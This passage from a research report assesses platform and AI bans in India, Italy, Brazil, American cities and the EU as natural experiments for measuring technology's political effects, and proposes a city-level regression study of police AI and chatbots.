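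India's TikTok ban did not remove ranked feeds. Within months, Google launched YouTube Shorts and Instagram promoted Reels, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok may be banned in the US*. Both rank videos for each user. Many Indians therefore swapped one company's ranked feed for another's, and Time's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok* describes 2020 as a chance for Meta and YouTube to grow. The ban might appear as a brief dip in exposure in a regression that measured exposure by the share of adults on a ranked feed.

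Many of the users surveyed in *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a study of Nepal's TikTok ban, found the videos on Facebook and Instagram similar to TikTok's, though some missed TikTok's recommendation system.

Academic work on India's TikTok ban has mostly examined the dispute around it. *TikTok politics* draws on interviews with policy makers, academics and people in the technology industry, and on a computer analysis of social media debate. Researchers could estimate the ban's effect on politics by comparing districts where many people used TikTok in 2019 with districts where few did, but this would measure the combined effect of losing TikTok's videos, creators and ranking. Kalra's experiment on a similar Indian platform was better suited to studying ranking because it changed only the order of the videos.

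### Italy's ChatGPT block

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and the block lasted four weeks. Because the reason was unrelated to elections or protest, this was closer to a clean test than the Indian ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France on GitHub, a site for sharing code. With fixed effects for each user and each day, they found that Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a new software version in the first two working days of the block. The effect then disappeared. The early drop was the only significant result among eight estimates for those two days. If the block had no effect and the eight estimates were independent, the chance of at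 least one significant result would still be about one in three.

*The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, a later analysis of 36,000 GitHub users, found the opposite for less experienced Italian developers, who produced more and better code in the days after the block. Experienced developers showed no systematic change overall. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) also used the block to study developers, with two-way fixed effects. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by about 9% during the block.

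None of these four studies measured a political outcome, and the four-week ChatGPT block was probably too short to have a measurable political effect. If a full year without ChatGPT changed a democracy score by 0.05, and the effect were proportional to time, four weeks would change the annual score by about 0.004, far too little for V-Dem's experts to detect.

Many Italians also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity software Tor both rose significantly. A political study would also need different comparison countries, because France had mass protests against a pension reform that spring.

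### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a nationwide ban on X on 30 August 2024, after the company refused to name a legal representative or remove accounts that the court said were spreading misinformation. The ban affected about 40 million users and lasted until 8 October. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December and estimated each person's ideology from the news sites they had shared before the ban.

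Their model gives the expected number of posts by user *i* on day *j*:

Expected posts = exp(User(*i*) + Day(*j*) + *β*(month) × Right(*i*))

User(*i*) and Day(*j*) are fixed effects, and Right(*i*) is 1 for right-leaning users and 0 for the rest. Each *β* therefore measures how much the activity gap between right-leaning and left-leaning users in a given month differed from the gap in June.

During the ban, right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active as left-leaning users. Suppose each side wrote 1,000 posts a day in June, and the left's total fell to 50 during the ban. The right would then have written 290, and its share of the posts would have risen from 50% to 85%, even though it too was posting much less. Ventura and colleagues suggest that getting around the ban signalled loyalty to the right, and that left-leaning users had less reason to stay once their allies had gone. About 9%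 of users never came back, and the platform was still more conservative at the end of the year.

Brazil's ban on X changed who used the platform, which is a political effect. But it does not isolate the effect of ranking, because it removed the ranked and chronological feeds together. CIVICUS's *The focus should be on holding social media companies accountable* reports that users appeared to move to Bluesky and Threads, and that the court imposed fines for reaching X through a VPN. The ban also overlapped with much of the campaign for the municipal elections, whose first round was on 6 October, two days before the ban ended.

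Blocking a platform can also lower a country's democracy score directly, because an expert might rate the country lower on freedom of expression when its courts block a social network.

### American cities that banned police AI

City bans on police use of facial recognition offer more cases. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* cites a trade association's count of 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont, with such bans. About 18 cities had such laws by the end of 2020, according to the same outlet's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Five more followed in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023.

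Kim and Joo studied full bans and found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes afterwards, with similar falls across races and genders. But many cities passed their bans after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, when they were also changing other police policies and homicides were rising. Either could have lowered that share.

After New Orleans repealed its ban on facial recognition in July 2022, police there used the software 13 times in nine months and made no arrests as a result. Such rare use could hardly have changed the share of crimes they solved, although other forces may use it much more.

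No amount of data from New Orleans or Oakland, California, would separate the effects of facial recognition from those of predictive policing, because each city changed its rules on both at the same time. The New Orleans council banned both in December 2020, as NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* records, and CPO Magazine reports that a 2022 vote lifted the limits on both. Oakland banned both in January 2021.

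Repeals, like bans, do not happen at random. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reports that when the New Orleans police chief asked for a repeal, homicides over the previous two years were 67% higher than in the two years before that. If violence later fell back to its usual level, a simple before-and-after comparison would make facial recognition look responsible for the drop.

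The date of a law may also differ from the date when police practice changed. Santa Cruz, California, began predictive policing in 2011, suspended it in 2017 and banned it in 2020, so a study that dated the change to 2020 would be three years late. Police may also continue a practice after a law restricts it. In cities with bans, police have asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The Marshall Project (2025) describes how New Orleans officers, despite the city's limits, downloaded an app that notified them when a private camera network detected someone on a wanted list.

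San Francisco banned government use of facial recognition in 2019, the first major American city to do so, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which expanded police surveillance powers. The 48 Hills opinion piece *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the ban no longer has any effect. A study that recorded only whether a city had a ban would count San Francisco as unexposed from 2019 on.

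### The EU AI Act's prohibitions

The European Union's AI Act prohibits nine AI practices across 27 countries, by the count in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts this addition as two prohibitions.

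The law applies very unevenly to the four technologies. According to Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the ban on crime prediction covers only forecasts about individuals, not places, and only those based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still search stored footage, and they may use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent attacks or find suspects in serious crimes, if national law allows it.

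The EU AI Act does not ban ranked feeds or political chatbots as such. Some respondents to a public consultation proposed banning AI-generated personas for political messaging. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists this among the suggestions that did not seem to meet the threshold for prohibition.

No good evaluation is possible yet. According to that report, from May 2026, the rules on enforcing the prohibitions would apply only from 2 August 2026, and countries were still appointing enforcement authorities. Most member states saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, partly because they had little practical experience of it. There have been barely four months of enforcement, and V-Dem scores end in 2025, so a study now would mostly measure the effect of an unenforced law.

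Even with more years of data, the effect of the prohibitions would be hard to isolate because they share a start date across the EU. In a study of EU countries alone, year fixed effects would absorb that effect. Comparing EU countries with others would mix it with the effects of everything else that changed in the EU, such as the rules on political advertising that took effect in October 2025, when Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements there.

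The differences that Article 5 also creates between member states are more promising. Each country decides whether to authorise live facial recognition within the exceptions, and it can choose stricter rules. Countries that pass such laws in different years could be compared with one another. The weakness of this approach is that a government may allow facial recognition for political reasons, as Hungary's did when it allowed its use at the Pride march in order to suppress the march.

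The Act will also improve the data. A court or independent authority must approve each use of live facial recognition, but in urgent cases police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. National authorities must report the number of these decisions to the Commission, which must publish annual reports. For many countries, these would be the first official yearly figures on police use of the technology, though they would cover only lawful uses.

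### Why country data will not be enough

There are fewer than 200 countries, and each measure of exposure covers a different set of them. A study that needed all four exposures would have to drop every country missing data on any of them. Beraja and colleagues limited their trade study to the 100 largest economies because the data on the rest were too sparse. If two exposures had a correlation of 0.9, a study that needed 150 countries to estimate one effect would need about 800 to estimate both with the same precision.

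Adding more years of data does not make up for this, because institutions change slowly. Suppose a dataset covers 150 countries over 15 years, or 2,250 rows, but only 30 countries had a clear institutional change. Those 30 changes provide most of the evidence, and the researcher has to use them to separate the effects of four technologies from one another, from many confounders and from chance.

Generative models have the fewest years of data. V-Dem's latest scores, for 2025, cover only three full years since ChatGPT's release. In a country that elects its legislature every four or five years, many lawmakers won their seats before the technology was in use. An effect that took two election cycles would not appear until the early 2030s.

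Estimating the combined effects of technologies takes even more data. Suppose a study has equal numbers of countries with ranked feeds only, generated content only, both and neither. Researchers can estimate the effect of feeds by comparing countries that have them with countries that don't. To find out whether feeds have a larger effect where there is generated content, they have to estimate the effect separately in countries with and without generated content, then compare the two estimates. The standard error of that difference is twice as large, so detecting a difference the same size as the effect of feeds takes four times as much data, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as much. With four technologies, there are six pairs to test.

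### A feasible study of American cities

Researchers could separate the effects of three of the technologies by comparing the 268 American cities in Johnson and colleagues' research, using data they can already collect. These cities share a national government, platforms and chatbots but differ in what their police do.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to 2025, one row per city per year (2,412 rows) |
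| Facial recognition | Searches per 1,000 residents on behalf of the city's police, including searches by neighbouring forces and private networks |
| Predictive policing | Share of patrol shifts in which officers received a software forecast |
| Generative models | City's share of workers in desk jobs in 2021, multiplied by the national share of adults using chatbots each year |
| Protest outcome | Attendance per 1,000 residents on days when the same protest took place in at least 100 cities |
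| Policing outcome | Gap between the rates at which police stop Black and white residents |
| Consultation outcome | Written comments submitted to the city council per 1,000 residents |
| Fixed effects | One for each city and one for each state in each year |
| Controls | Income, police officers per resident, violent crime a year before the exposure, and Twitter use in 2016 multiplied by a marker for each year |

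For each outcome, the regression would be

Outcome(*i*, *t*) = *b*₁ × Faces(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b*₂ × Forecasts(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b*₃ × Generated(*i*, *t*) + *c* × Controls(*i*, *t*) + City(*i*) + State-year(*s*, *t*) + Error(*i*, *t*)

The state-year terms limit comparisons to cities in the same state and year, so a new governor, a state law or a statewide rise in chatbot use cannot produce the result. The study does not estimate a separate effect for ranked feeds because the large platforms ranked their feeds in every city throughout the period. Experiments can measure that effect better, and the control for earlier Twitter use limits its influence here.

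Researchers would get the police data through public records requests, which American forces have to answer, though often slowly and with exemptions. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a public dataset, has recorded American protests since 2017. Nationwide protests such as the Women's March of January 2017 are useful because the grievance is the same everywhere, whereas a local scandal could both cause protests and lead police to buy software. The analysis should be repeated without data from 2020, when many protesters wore masks against COVID-19.

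If each technology has its own effect, the nine estimates should look like this:

| Outcome | Facial recognition | Predictive policing | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at national protests | Falls | No change | No change |
| Racial gap in police stops | No change | Widens | No change |
| Written comments to the council | No change | No change | Rises |

Before looking at any outcomes, the researchers should publish these predictions and calculate how strongly the exposures are correlated. Suppose 100 of the 268 cities start or stop using facial recognition, and the change in log attendance has a standard deviation of 0.5 across cities. If the correlation between facial recognition and predictive policing is 0.5, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an 18% fall in attendance. If the correlation is 0.9, attendance would have to fall by about 33% for the study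 to have the same chance of detecting it. In that case the researchers should either combine the two into one measure of police AI and report that they have done so, or find more cities.

Researchers should also check whether attendance was already falling before police adopted the software, and compare new adopters only with cities that had not yet adopted it. They should check earlier trends in comments too. If comments were already rising faster in cities with many desk jobs in 2021 and early 2022, remote work or the pandemic would be a better explanation than ChatGPT.

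A study could fail to detect an effect of predictive policing on protest even if one exists. The main test should therefore be whether facial recognition reduces protest attendance significantly more than predictive policing does, with equivalent comparisons for the other two outcomes. Similar effects of all three technologies on all three outcomes would support the theory of one shared process. If the effects appeared only in cities whose leaders had campaigned for tougher policing, they would probably depend more on what leaders want than on the technology.
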